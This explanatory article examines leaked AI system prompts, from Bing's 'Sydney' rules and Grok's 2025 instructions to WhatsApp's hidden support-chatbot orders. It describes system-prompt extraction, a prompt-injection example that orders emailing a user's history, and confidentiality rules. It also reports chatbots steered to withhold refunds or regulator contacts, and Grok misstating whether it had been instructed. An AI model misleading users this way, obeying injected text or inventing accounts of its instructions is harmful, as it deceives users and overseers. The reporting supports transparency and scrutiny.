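# Leaked system prompts as evidence of how AI products are steered

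## What a system prompt is and how outsiders obtain it

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before a user's first message to an AI chatbot. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on large language models, programs that generate text in response to text. The same model can serve as a tutor, a shopping assistant or a coding tool, depending on its system prompt. Companies train their models to rank these instructions, which most users never see, above what the user types.

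The operator is the company that deploys a model in a product and writes its instructions. OpenAI operates ChatGPT and also built the model behind it, while a bank with a chatbot on its website usually rents a model from another company. Since early 2023, outsiders have obtained many operators' instructions. These leaked prompts have become evidence about steering, the use of instructions to push a product's answers in the operator's chosen direction. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of commercial prompts, points out that a carefully trained model can still work against its users if the operator instructs it to put engagement ahead of accuracy.

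Much of what operators write in system prompts covers routine details. The programmer Simon Willison has collected examples on his blog since the early days of these products, under *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in its coding tool, Codex, rule out talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and other creatures unless the user's query makes them relevant. Claude Opus 5's training data ended before US export controls took two other Claude models offline for nearly three weeks in June 2026, so Anthropic's prompt for the model includes a notice about the controls. Instructions can also make up most of a feature. When OpenAI added a tutoring setting called study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, it said the feature was powered by custom system instructions written with teachers.

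### What the model receives

Before a model produces an answer, the product's software assembles one long text for it. The system prompt normally comes first, accompanied by descriptions of the tools the model can use, such as a web browser or an image generator. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, places these descriptions in the same messages as the instructions, along with the syntax for calling each tool. If the model calls a tool, the software appends the result to the conversation and runs the model again, so web pages and retrieved documents also become part of the input. Operators often add instructions on when to search and which sources to trust.

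Many products also insert stored memories, which are notes on the user from earlier conversations. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the Model Spec added a subsection on how models should use memories and other context to interpret what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The user's own message may be a small fraction of the text the model receives. In a very long conversation, ChatGPT drops some of the older text to make room, and the user may not know which parts.

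Each piece of a model's input has a label showing whether it came from the operator, the user or a tool. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) explains that these labels are conventions and do not isolate the pieces from one another. The model processes everything as a single stream and has to learn from training which parts carry authority. It can therefore repeat the operator's instructions just as it can repeat anything else in its input.

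One hidden line in a system prompt can change what a customer learns about her options. Suppose a passenger tells an airline's chatbot that the airline has cancelled her flight and asks what she can get. Under ordinary instructions, the chatbot replies that she can choose between a new flight and a refund. The airline then adds a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot to offer a travel voucher first and mention refunds only if the customer asks for one. The same model now answers the same question with a friendly offer of a voucher and a link to claim it. Nothing in the reply is false, but the passenger cannot tell from it that a refund was available. If she finds out later, she still cannot tell whether the airline arranged the omission or the model gave a poor answer.

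The airline could add that line in the morning and delete it in the afternoon. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) stresses that an operator can edit a prompt's text and have the change take effect at once, without retraining the model. A leaked prompt without a date is therefore hard to connect to any particular answer.

### Whose instruction wins

Instructions to a model often conflict, and the companies that build models have written rules for settling these conflicts. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec puts "root" rules at the top, mostly prohibitions on serious harm, which nobody can override in a conversation. Below them come system-level instructions, which only OpenAI can supply, then those of developers, then those of users. Defaults of style and tone rank lowest, and a user can override them through context alone. For example, a request to talk like a pirate is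 enough to lift the default against swearing. Tool results and quoted text have no authority. Neumann and colleagues reproduce an example that shows why, in which a page of basketball scores also contains an order to email the user's conversation history to a stranger.

OpenAI reserves "system message" for its own instructions and calls an outside operator's text a "developer message", whereas most people who write about the subject call both system prompts, which can be confusing. *Claude's new constitution*, which introduces Anthropic's document setting out Claude's intended values, names three "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and end users. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

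In the airline example, this ranking puts the voucher instruction above a passenger's general wish for full information, though the instruction could not make the chatbot help someone build a bomb. OpenAI defends the latitude it gives developers by arguing that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will do worse in an open market. That argument depends on users being able to notice the restrictions, but the same Model Spec acknowledges that users may be unaware of developer and system messages, and that their goals may differ from the developer's. OpenAI is stricter with its own products, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats its commitment never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. The company encourages outside developers to follow the same principles but does not require them to.

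Even developers may not see the whole input. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's developer interface, and the only instruction he added was to speak French. GPT-5 replied in French with the correct date, which Willison had not supplied. He concluded that OpenAI was adding a hidden prompt above the developer's. The Model Spec allows OpenAI to insert system messages whose existence and contents developers do not know.

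Much of what shapes a chatbot's answers is not in its prompt. Some of it comes from training. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about Claude's values that was not in its system prompt, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reported that the version Anthropic released in January 2026 was more than ten times as long as the model's published prompt. OpenAI acknowledges that training can also inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with its Model Spec. Answers also depend on filters, which are separate programs that check messages and block some of them, and on routing, where software decides which of several models will answer a question. If a chatbot refuses to discuss an election, the cause could be training, a filter or routing, so a system prompt that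 does not mention elections is not evidence that the operator did nothing to steer answers about them.

### Four routes to the text

Most leaked prompts come from extraction, which means getting a model to repeat its own instructions. Operators commonly forbid this in the prompt itself, but the prohibition is just another instruction, and how reliably a model follows it depends on the model's training. In a test published in November 2026, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues got 296 of 363 models to disclose a random code that they had been instructed to protect in the system prompt. Because an extracted prompt is model output, it may contain gaps, paraphrase or invention.

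Operators sometimes expose a system prompt by accident, in a file or on a web page. In August 2025 the website of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, exposed the prompts for several of its personas, including a "crazy conspiracist". Users may also be able to read the instructions of tools that run on their own computers, since those instructions may pass through the machine on the way to the model. Text obtained either way is more likely to be word for word what the operator wrote, because no model has to recite it, but it could still be a draft or a version the operator had already replaced.

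Some operators publish their system prompts. Anthropic's archive of prompts for its Claude chat products goes back to July 2024. xAI posted prompts for Grok on the code-sharing site GitHub during 2025, though not always completely. Willison overlooked these when he described Anthropic in April 2026 as the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its user-facing chat systems. Companies that release a tool's source code usually release its prompts with it, as the French company Mistral did with its coding agent Vibe in December 2025.

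Courts and regulators can obtain system prompts that have not been leaked or published by the operator. A Shanghai court examined the system prompts of an AI companion app in a criminal case against two of its developers, and some governments now require vendors to disclose prompts so that officials can check compliance. This route gives the best assurance that a prompt is authentic, because the operator is accountable to an authority for what it hands over, but the public may see only what a judgment quotes.

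Even critics partly accept operators' reasons for keeping system prompts secret. Neumann and colleagues list protecting proprietary work and keeping users from finding ways around safety rules, and Lin and colleagues call the secrecy "partly legitimate" on similar grounds. But secrecy is a weak security measure. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, advises developers to assume that a system prompt will not stay secret and to keep passwords and access keys out of it.

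### Bing's "Sydney"

System prompts became widely known through a case in February 2023. Within days of Microsoft launching a chatbot in its Bing search engine, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, extracted a list of rules in which the chatbot was called Sydney. Willison (2023) posted an excerpt on 9 February. The rules required the chatbot to identify itself as "Bing Search" and barred it from disclosing the name Sydney. They also barred it from writing jokes, poems or stories for influential politicians, activists or heads of state. If a user asked to see the rules, the chatbot was to say that they were "confidential and permanent".

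MSPoweruser's *New Bing discloses alias 'Sydney,' other original directives after prompt injection attack* reported that a second student, Marvin von Hagen, separately obtained matching rules. The match made it less likely that the model had invented them. Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, confirmed on 14 February that the text was genuine, according to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database. In a statement quoted in The Verge's *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules and why it says it's named Sydney*, Roulston said that Sydney was the code name of an earlier chat experiment and that the rules were part of "an evolving list of controls".

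At the time, people mostly saw the leak as a security failure. *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023), an entry in the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes it that way. The steering in the Sydney rules was fairly mild. The line on politicians and activists is the closest they came to a political instruction, and it reads more like caution about embarrassment than support for a side. The wording about confidentiality stayed in use longer than the product. Neumann and colleagues found "confidential and permanent" again in Microsoft's teaching material for developers, as a model answer to users who ask for a system prompt.

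### The collections on GitHub

Volunteers now routinely collect leaked prompts, mostly on GitHub. One of the best-known collections is CL4R1T4S, which a pseudonymous extractor called Pliny started on 4 March 2025, according to the *CL4R1T4S* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects. Its aim is openly political, and Pliny (2025) writes in *CL4R1T4S* that anyone who uses an AI without knowing its system prompt is talking to "a shadow-puppet". Contributors must give the model's name and version and, "if known", the date of extraction. Notes on the context are optional.

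Another collection, system_prompts_leaks, has a more neutral tone. Its documentation, *System Prompts Leaks*, lists prompts for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and by late 2026 the collection covered models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Context Awesome's directory page, *system_prompts_leaks*, shows that it has about 70,000 stars, the bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. A third collection, kept by the user x1xhlol, concentrates on coding and app-building products such as Cursor, Devin and Replit.

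Popularity doesn't show that a leaked prompt is accurate. LeakHub, a companion site to CL4R1T4S, tries to check accuracy by marking a prompt as verified once two different users have confirmed it, and it awards points to contributors. Agreement between two users is some evidence of accuracy, as it was with Sydney. But two people can get the same incomplete text from the same model, and the scoring system rewards them for agreeing.

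Before using an entry in these collections as evidence, a researcher has to ask whether the text is real, whether it is complete, and whether it changes what the product does. A model can make up plausible instructions, and one with web access can return another product's prompt that it found online. In July 2025 a user shared what looked like fragments of the system prompt for Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of xAI's Grok. Willison noted that the system might have searched the web and returned the prompt for ordinary Grok.

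Both leaked and published system prompts can be incomplete. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared five leaked Claude files with Anthropic's official versions and found that the leaked files each had roughly 17,000 more words, mostly about tools. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a set of instructions that included a line missing from the prompts it had published.

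Even a complete and genuine system prompt doesn't show what effect its instructions have. Microsoft told its chatbot not to disclose the name Sydney, but the chatbot did, which is how the name became public. Measuring an instruction's effect requires asking the same model the same questions with and without the instruction, then comparing the answers.

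## Grok in 2025: instructions about Musk, Trump and South Africa

Three times in 2025, xAI had to explain why Grok was giving slanted or bizarre answers about politics, and each time it traced the problem to Grok's instructions. Grok is both a chat assistant and an account on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. The two have separate system prompts.

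### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and within days some of its answers had embarrassed the company. When users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, Grok named Donald Trump first. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI added an instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases while engineers looked for the cause. The company was open about that patch. Users discovered another one themselves.

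On the weekend of 22 and 23 February, people asked Grok who was the biggest spreader of misinformation with its "Think" setting on, which displays the model's reasoning before the answer. The reasoning included a reference to an explicit instruction not to name Trump or Musk. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) reproduced the result once, but by Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again. A user who posts as Wyatt Walls published screenshots with the wording "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

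The instruction didn't work reliably. Jones (2025), in *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*, describes an archived conversation in which Grok still called Musk "a notable contender" for the title and disclosed the instruction. When Jones later asked Grok whether it had ever received such an instruction, it first answered no and then called the episode "a blip". Grok's answers alone would not have settled whether the instruction had existed.

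Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, confirmed the instruction in a series of posts on X (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said it had been added by an employee who had come from OpenAI and "hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He also said that xAI had reversed the change once users pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point". The posts date from 23 February 2025, although some later accounts, including AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, place the episode in 2024.

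The text is about as well authenticated as a leaked line can be, because users extracted it, a news outlet reproduced the behaviour, and a senior engineer at xAI confirmed it. There is much less evidence about who wrote it. Only Babuschkin has described the employee, without naming them, and xAI did not immediately answer when Euronews asked it to confirm his account. Babuschkin also said that reviewers had missed the change before a larger update went out, which suggests that a review took place and failed. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer quoted in VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, publicly asked whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review.

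The line names two people and one accusation, so it is hard to read as a general rule about the quality of sources. Whoever wrote it must have expected it to shield Musk and Trump, but that doesn't show that either of them asked for it. An employee who wanted to please the owner, or was tired of seeing screenshots of Grok insulting him, could have written the same words.

Latin Times (2025) reproduces a post in which Walls called the line part of the prompt "that returns search results". If Walls was right, the model received the line along with search results, and only when it searched. Anyone who extracted the fixed prompt from a conversation without a search would have had an accurate copy that contained nothing about Musk, and could easily have concluded that xAI had given no such instruction.

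Babuschkin presented the episode as proof that openness worked, since xAI did not protect its prompts and users had caught the problem. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this instruction was only meant to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the post about not protecting prompts had disappeared by July.

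By 13 April, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 had stopped naming Musk and Trump and instead answered that the biggest source of misinformation was difficult to identify. The Decoder got the same answer after rephrasing the question and concluded that xAI had probably changed the behaviour on purpose. That may be right, but no instruction came to light this time. Retraining or a different choice of search sources could also explain the change, and neither would appear in a system prompt.

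### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, the @grok account began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The phrase refers to the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are being killed in an organised campaign. There is no evidence of such a campaign, but Musk, who grew up in South Africa, has often promoted the idea. When one user asked whether a figure for the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary was correct, the account replied with an explanation of the genocide claim and an anti-apartheid song. It also raised the subject under a video of a kitten playing in a sink.

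According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, New York Times investigative reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the replies, and Gizmodo and CNBC independently confirmed the pattern. The replies stopped within hours, and many of the posts were deleted.

xAI commented late the next day. In the statement, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes, the company said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", broke internal policies and got around the company's code review. xAI did not name the person or release the wording.

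Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, asked Grok about its behaviour and posted a screenshot of what the chatbot called its verbatim instruction. The supposed instruction was to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect that view "even if the query is unrelated". AI Futures Project reprinted it in full but warned that Grok might have made it up.

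The part about unrelated queries closely matches what users saw, but the part about accepting the narrative fits less well. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes at length the Scherzer reply, in which Grok called the claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had described it as "imagined". This mismatch isn't decisive, because Grok was also supposedly told to acknowledge the complexity of the issue. A more serious problem is that Grok could search X, which was full of posts about its odd behaviour that day, so it could have produced a convincing instruction when asked to explain itself, whether or not it had received one. The wording therefore remains unauthenticated, even though xAI confirmed that an instruction of roughly this kind existed.

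xAI conceded more about intent in May than it had in February, when it said an employee had been trying to help. In May it said someone had directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political subject, which is steering. It is still not clear who did it. Many people suspected Musk, who was posting about violence against white South Africans the same week, as the Trump administration admitted a group of them as refugees. That evidence is circumstantial, and it would fit equally well with an employee who shared Musk's views or wanted to impress him.

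Users noticed the change because Grok raised the subject in answers to unrelated questions. If it had done so only when people asked about South Africa, its replies would have looked like the ordinary opinions of a chatbot that Musk advertised as less liberal than its rivals, and reporters would have had little reason to ask about the prompt.

Within two days Grok had also said it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI blamed this on the same unauthorised change, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, but the company's authorised instructions may have contributed. The prompts xAI published that week described Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, and told it not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. A model that applies such instructions indiscriminately could well express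 doubt about even a figure as well documented as the Holocaust death toll.

xAI's main remedy was to publish the prompts on GitHub. It also promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, thought publication could be a good step, but warned in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* (2025) that it could turn out to be "transparency theater" that would end as soon as it embarrassed Musk.

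### July: "politically incorrect" claims and "MechaHitler"

Musk had been complaining that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on Friday 4 July he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the next three days xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt. Willison reproduces both in *14 posts tagged “grok”*. In the first, xAI told Grok to use a wide range of sources on current events and contested claims, and to "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased." It added that Grok had no need to repeat this to the user. In the second, xAI told Grok that it "should not shy away" from politically incorrect claims, provided it could substantiate them well.

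These lines went further than the May prompt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on the morning of 8 July that users were already noticing a change. In one reply, Grok had said that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Grok's replies on X became openly antisemitic that day. It wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept appearing in "extreme leftist activism", named Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused the account's replies that evening.

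Willison guessed that the new lines had caused the problem, and xAI seems to have agreed, because it quickly deleted the sentence about politically incorrect claims. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates the removal to Tuesday 8 July, while Neumann and colleagues date the GitHub edit to 9 July. Time zones may explain the difference, since Tuesday afternoon in California is already Wednesday in Germany, where Neumann's team works. Or xAI may have changed the live product before it updated the public copy.

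Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. xAI gave a much more detailed one late on Friday 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company said, an update to code "upstream" of the X bot had brought a set of "deprecated", or retired, instructions back into use. They stayed in force for 16 hours. To find the cause, engineers ran ablations, tests in which they take out parts of a system to see which ones change its behaviour, and they identified three lines:

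- one that told Grok to "tell it like it is" without being "afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- one that told it to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply;
- one that began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

According to xAI, these lines together led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo any hatred already in a thread. No rogue employee was involved. Neumann and colleagues write that xAI attributed the July posts to "unauthorized changes", but the company gave that explanation for the May incident.

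xAI was therefore blaming instructions that the public had never seen. Willison searched the GitHub history and found that the line about offending people was not in it. Whether the account is true is difficult to judge from outside. The timing supports it: the complaints that Quiroz-Gutierrez collected by Tuesday morning concern a conservative slant and nothing like praise of Hitler, which is what one would expect if the published edits caused the first and the retired lines the second. The explanation was also convenient, however, since it put the fault on old code and cleared a policy that xAI had adopted days earlier. The company released no results from its ablations, so nobody else could check them.

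The prompt can't fully explain Grok's behaviour either. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small change to the system prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. On this view, the instructions triggered behaviour that xAI's training had failed to prevent. In June, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. He received many false ones, but it isn't known whether any of them were used to train the model running in July.

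### The edits of 12 and 15 July

On 12 July, three days after the deletion, xAI restored the idea in different words: "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated". It added that Grok is not afraid to make fair and rational criticisms. The new line allowed Grok to make politically incorrect claims rather than pressing it to, as the deleted sentence had. Restoring the line in a milder form makes sense if xAI's ablations had ruled out the published version as the cause of the problem.

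This sequence is better evidence of what xAI wanted than anything from February or May. The company wrote the line, published it, withdrew it during a scandal and brought it back within days, so a rogue employee cannot explain it. The line's purpose matches Musk's public complaints, and it seems to have had some effect. In New York Times tests summarised by The Decoder, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions by 11 July. The edits do not show that xAI wanted the antisemitic posts for which it apologised.

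Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, had its own prompt. An unofficial copy, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), keeps the older "should not shy away" sentence but requires "empirical evidence", not anecdotes, for politically incorrect claims. It also tells the model to assume that X users, as well as the media, are biased. If the copy is genuine, xAI was giving its products somewhat different versions of the same policy at the same time, and deleting the instruction from one file would not have meant that the company had dropped it everywhere.

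A GitHub edit of 15 July deleted a line that gave Grok a "fantastic sense of dry humor", allowed vulgarity and told it never to "parrot the crap from context". That last phrase reads like a hasty attempt to stop Grok from echoing the posts around it, the fault xAI had just described. The edit also added an instruction that responses "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated views of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This addition responded to reports that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions.

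xAI also changed a separate file because of a stranger problem. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found the jokes about the previous week and answered accordingly. The new instruction told it to distrust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases, and xAI later added the words "even when asked". The unofficial copy of 13 July already contains this instruction. If its date is right, the line was in use two days before xAI announced it.

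### How complete the GitHub record is

GitHub stores each edit (a "commit") to xAI's published prompts with its date and the exact words added or removed. Leaks usually lack this information, and xAI cannot easily disown what it published itself. Without the GitHub record, outsiders would probably have known that Grok's prompt mentioned politically incorrect claims in July, but not that xAI removed the line and put it back.

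The files contain a template, though, so the text that reaches the model varies from one conversation to the next. In the version that AI Futures Project quotes, some passages appear only if search or memory is switched on. xAI also updated the files by hand. After the July omission, Willison urged the company to automate repository updates whenever a new prompt went live, and called the manual process "clearly not adequate for the job".

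The omission suggests that an operator can keep its published main prompt accurate and up to date and still leave out the instructions that cause trouble, because they may be stored elsewhere. The February line reportedly came with search results, and the July lines came through upstream code. Some people suspected that the May instruction had also entered through a secondary tool, although xAI said it was in the bot's prompt.

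xAI later stopped updating the repository. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, showed that the last commit was six months old. It rated the project "Inactive", though its description still said "actively updated". The volunteer collection *System Prompts Leaks* had listed a prompt for Grok 4.2 by April 2026. For at least half a year, people who wanted to know xAI's current instructions to Grok had to rely on leaked prompts again, with the doubts about authenticity that publication was supposed to remove. It is unclear whether xAI resumed its updates later in 2026.

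The company did publish other prompts that summer, again under pressure. In July 2026 users found that its coding tool, Grok Build, could upload whole folders, including passwords and private documents, from their computers to xAI's storage. xAI disabled the feature and released the tool's source code and system prompts. Willison, in *13 posts tagged “xai”*, found that the release consisted of a single commit, so it doesn't show how the instructions had changed. The main prompt contains no ban on revealing it, but the prompt for subagents, the helper models that handle parts of a task, includes an instruction not to reveal its contents to the user.

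## WhatsApp's support chatbot in 2026: instructions not to mention regulators

In October 2026, a leak at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, exposed instructions for its support chatbot, which people reach by messaging WhatsApp Support in the app. The instructions covered what the chatbot should tell customers with a problem or complaint. They resemble the airline's voucher line much more closely than anything in Grok's prompts does.

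Redact, which sells software for deleting old posts, messages and personal data in bulk, found the text on 8 October. It was in the code of WhatsApp's public help pages, which a browser downloads but does not fully display. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026), written by Redact's founder, describes the search. The company read all 545 pages that the help centre links to and counted 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the text was near a page element named "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude". "LLM" usually stands for large language model.

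Two blocks attracted nearly all the attention, but most were harmless. WhatsApp used these to clarify words that people confuse, describe its paid plans and send questions to the right page. In one, it told the chatbot to treat a user's remark about being deaf as context about the person, not as a request for support. In another, it told the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age (The Hacker News, *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages*, 2026).

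### Locked-out users and legal threats

The first was on the page about deleting an account. Users can do this only inside the app, on their main phone and with a working number, so anyone who has lost the phone or the number can't delete their account. In a visible note, WhatsApp tells them that the account will be deleted anyway, 30 days after deactivation or generally after 120 days without use (365 in the United States). In the hidden text, WhatsApp repeated these periods and instructed the chatbot not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually or recommend using a different phone with an active number. The third instruction was "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority."

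WhatsApp took the same approach on its page about deactivating accounts, where a hidden block described waiting as "the ONLY correct answer" for a user who had lost their number.

The second block of instructions, on the page about reporting and blocking other users, applied once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. From then on, the chatbot was not to quote or interpret WhatsApp's terms of service, its privacy policy or any other legal document. It was also not to make any statement about the company's liability, and it was to refer the user to a qualified lawyer. WhatsApp also told it not to "reference, cite, or interpret" privacy laws, "including when a user raises them directly", and gave as examples the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and its counterparts in Brazil and California.

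Read literally, the first block is narrower than some of the headlines about it. WhatsApp forbade the chatbot to recommend a regulator, but the chatbot could still have answered a user who asked outright which authority supervises the company. The second block is broader, since it would have applied to a user who wrote that their lawyer had told them to ask about the GDPR, and the chatbot would then have been instructed not to discuss the law at all.

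### The European privacy policy

WhatsApp (2026) tells European users that they may complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator under the GDPR, or to any other competent authority. This appears in the section on exercising their rights in the privacy policy that took effect on 2 July, and The Hacker News quotes the relevant passages. WhatsApp (2024) had already used the same sentence about complaints in a notice for people who contact its users from other messaging apps.

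The conflict is clearest on complaints, because WhatsApp informed Europeans of their right to complain to regulators but instructed its chatbot not to recommend doing so. The two texts are closer on deletion. WhatsApp acknowledges in the policy that users can always request the erasure of their data, and it only forbade the chatbot to suggest that the company could delete an account for them. These positions could be reconciled, since a right to request erasure doesn't mean that support staff can carry it out on the spot. But a locked-out user who was told only that they had to wait would be unlikely to realize that they could still file a request.

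The second block conflicts with the policy less obviously. WhatsApp barred the chatbot from quoting the privacy policy, including its passage on complaints, to anyone who mentioned a lawyer. Those users were the most likely to need that passage.

A case from before the leak suggests what a complaint can achieve. In January 2023 someone emailed WhatsApp asking it to erase their data, and the same day received an automated reply that did not address the request. That March they complained to Sweden's data protection authority, which passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. According to the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), the person had written to an address that WhatsApp did not use for such requests, and WhatsApp had not followed its process for forwarding these emails. The company apologised and confirmed it had no accounts under the phone numbers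 the person had given.

The Irish regulator forwarded that answer in September 2024, 18 months after the complaint. Someone who only wanted an old account deleted would usually have done better to wait the 120 days. But waiting only works if the account is inactive, so it may not help someone whose phone a thief is still using. In the Swedish case, WhatsApp gave a proper answer only after a regulator got involved.

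### Authentication

This leak is much better authenticated than most. WhatsApp's own servers sent the text to anyone who opened the pages. Nobody had to prompt a model to recite its instructions, so the text cannot be something a model made up.

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit that stores dated copies of web pages, independently saved the account-deletion page, so the hidden text can be checked without relying on Redact, which could in principle have altered what it copied. The Archive's copy of 9 October contains the hidden text and its copy of 18 October does not. Redact found that both blocks were still online late on 15 October and that all 102 were gone by the early hours of 18 October. Journalists at the technology magazine WIRED also found the instructions in archived copies from 9 October, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

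WhatsApp spokesperson Joshua Breckman then confirmed to WIRED that the blocks were instructions for the support chatbot, and said that a bug, since fixed, had exposed them. Without that statement, outsiders would have had to infer the blocks' purpose from the element's name and from a single block that named the chatbot. The total of 102 still comes only from Redact, although WhatsApp does not seem to have disputed it.

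Redact has a commercial interest in the story, because people who are frustrated about deleting their data are its potential customers. This calls for more caution about its framing than about the prompt's text. For example, Saltman writes that the only answer for someone locked out was "to wait up to a year", but that period applies to the United States. Users with GDPR rights would generally have waited 120 days.

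The archived copies show that the text was online on 9 October, but not when WhatsApp wrote it. *Chatbot do WhatsApp tinha ordens secretas* (Fonseca, 2026) notes that the company did not say how long the instructions had been visible. The chatbot may have kept receiving them after they disappeared from the web pages, because the bug WhatsApp described was only that they were exposed, and the company could have fixed that without changing them.

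### Instructions attached to help pages

The hidden blocks were in the text of help pages, not in a main system prompt. WhatsApp has not explained how they reached the chatbot, but its software probably looks up the help page that matches a user's question and gives the model the page's full text, including the hidden blocks. If so, the regulator instruction applied only in conversations about deleting an account. Extracting the chatbot's system prompt in a conversation about something else would not have revealed it, just as a copy of Grok's fixed prompt might have lacked the February 2025 line about Musk and Trump.

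This arrangement also makes it harder to judge how strongly the instructions bound the chatbot. OpenAI's rules give retrieved text no authority, but WhatsApp put its own instructions in its documents. Its chatbot may give such text more authority than OpenAI's rules do, or the software may move the blocks to a more authoritative position before passing them to the model.

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*, Redact reported that WhatsApp's servers also sent the blocks to the crawlers that collect pages for the Google and Bing search engines. A rival chatbot that looked up how to delete a WhatsApp account might therefore have retrieved the instruction not to recommend a regulator. WhatsApp did not say whether this was possible, but a well-trained model should have ignored any such instruction it retrieved.

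Redact also checked 300 help pages for Facebook and Instagram, which run on the same system, and found no such blocks. Meta may not write such instructions for those products, or the bug may not have exposed them.

### WhatsApp's explanation

Breckman said the support chatbots are meant to give people good advice about WhatsApp itself and "not to offer legal advice". He added that the company provides transparent information about users' rights.

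Legal caution explains most of the second block. A support chatbot should not assess whether WhatsApp owes someone damages, and a mistake could be expensive. Cornelißen cites a recent ruling against Google by a court in Aachen, Germany, as a sign that a chatbot's answer can legally count as the company's own statement. Any cautious legal department would want the lines on liability, legal opinions and contract interpretation.

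The ban on mentioning privacy law is harder to justify on this ground. Telling a user that the GDPR lets them request erasure, and linking to the right form, involves no legal judgment. WhatsApp could reply that a model allowed to mention a law will soon start interpreting it, so a blanket ban is safer. That worry is reasonable, but there are other ways to address it. Cornelißen recommends giving the chatbot a fixed, lawyer-approved answer on how to request data, have it erased or complain.

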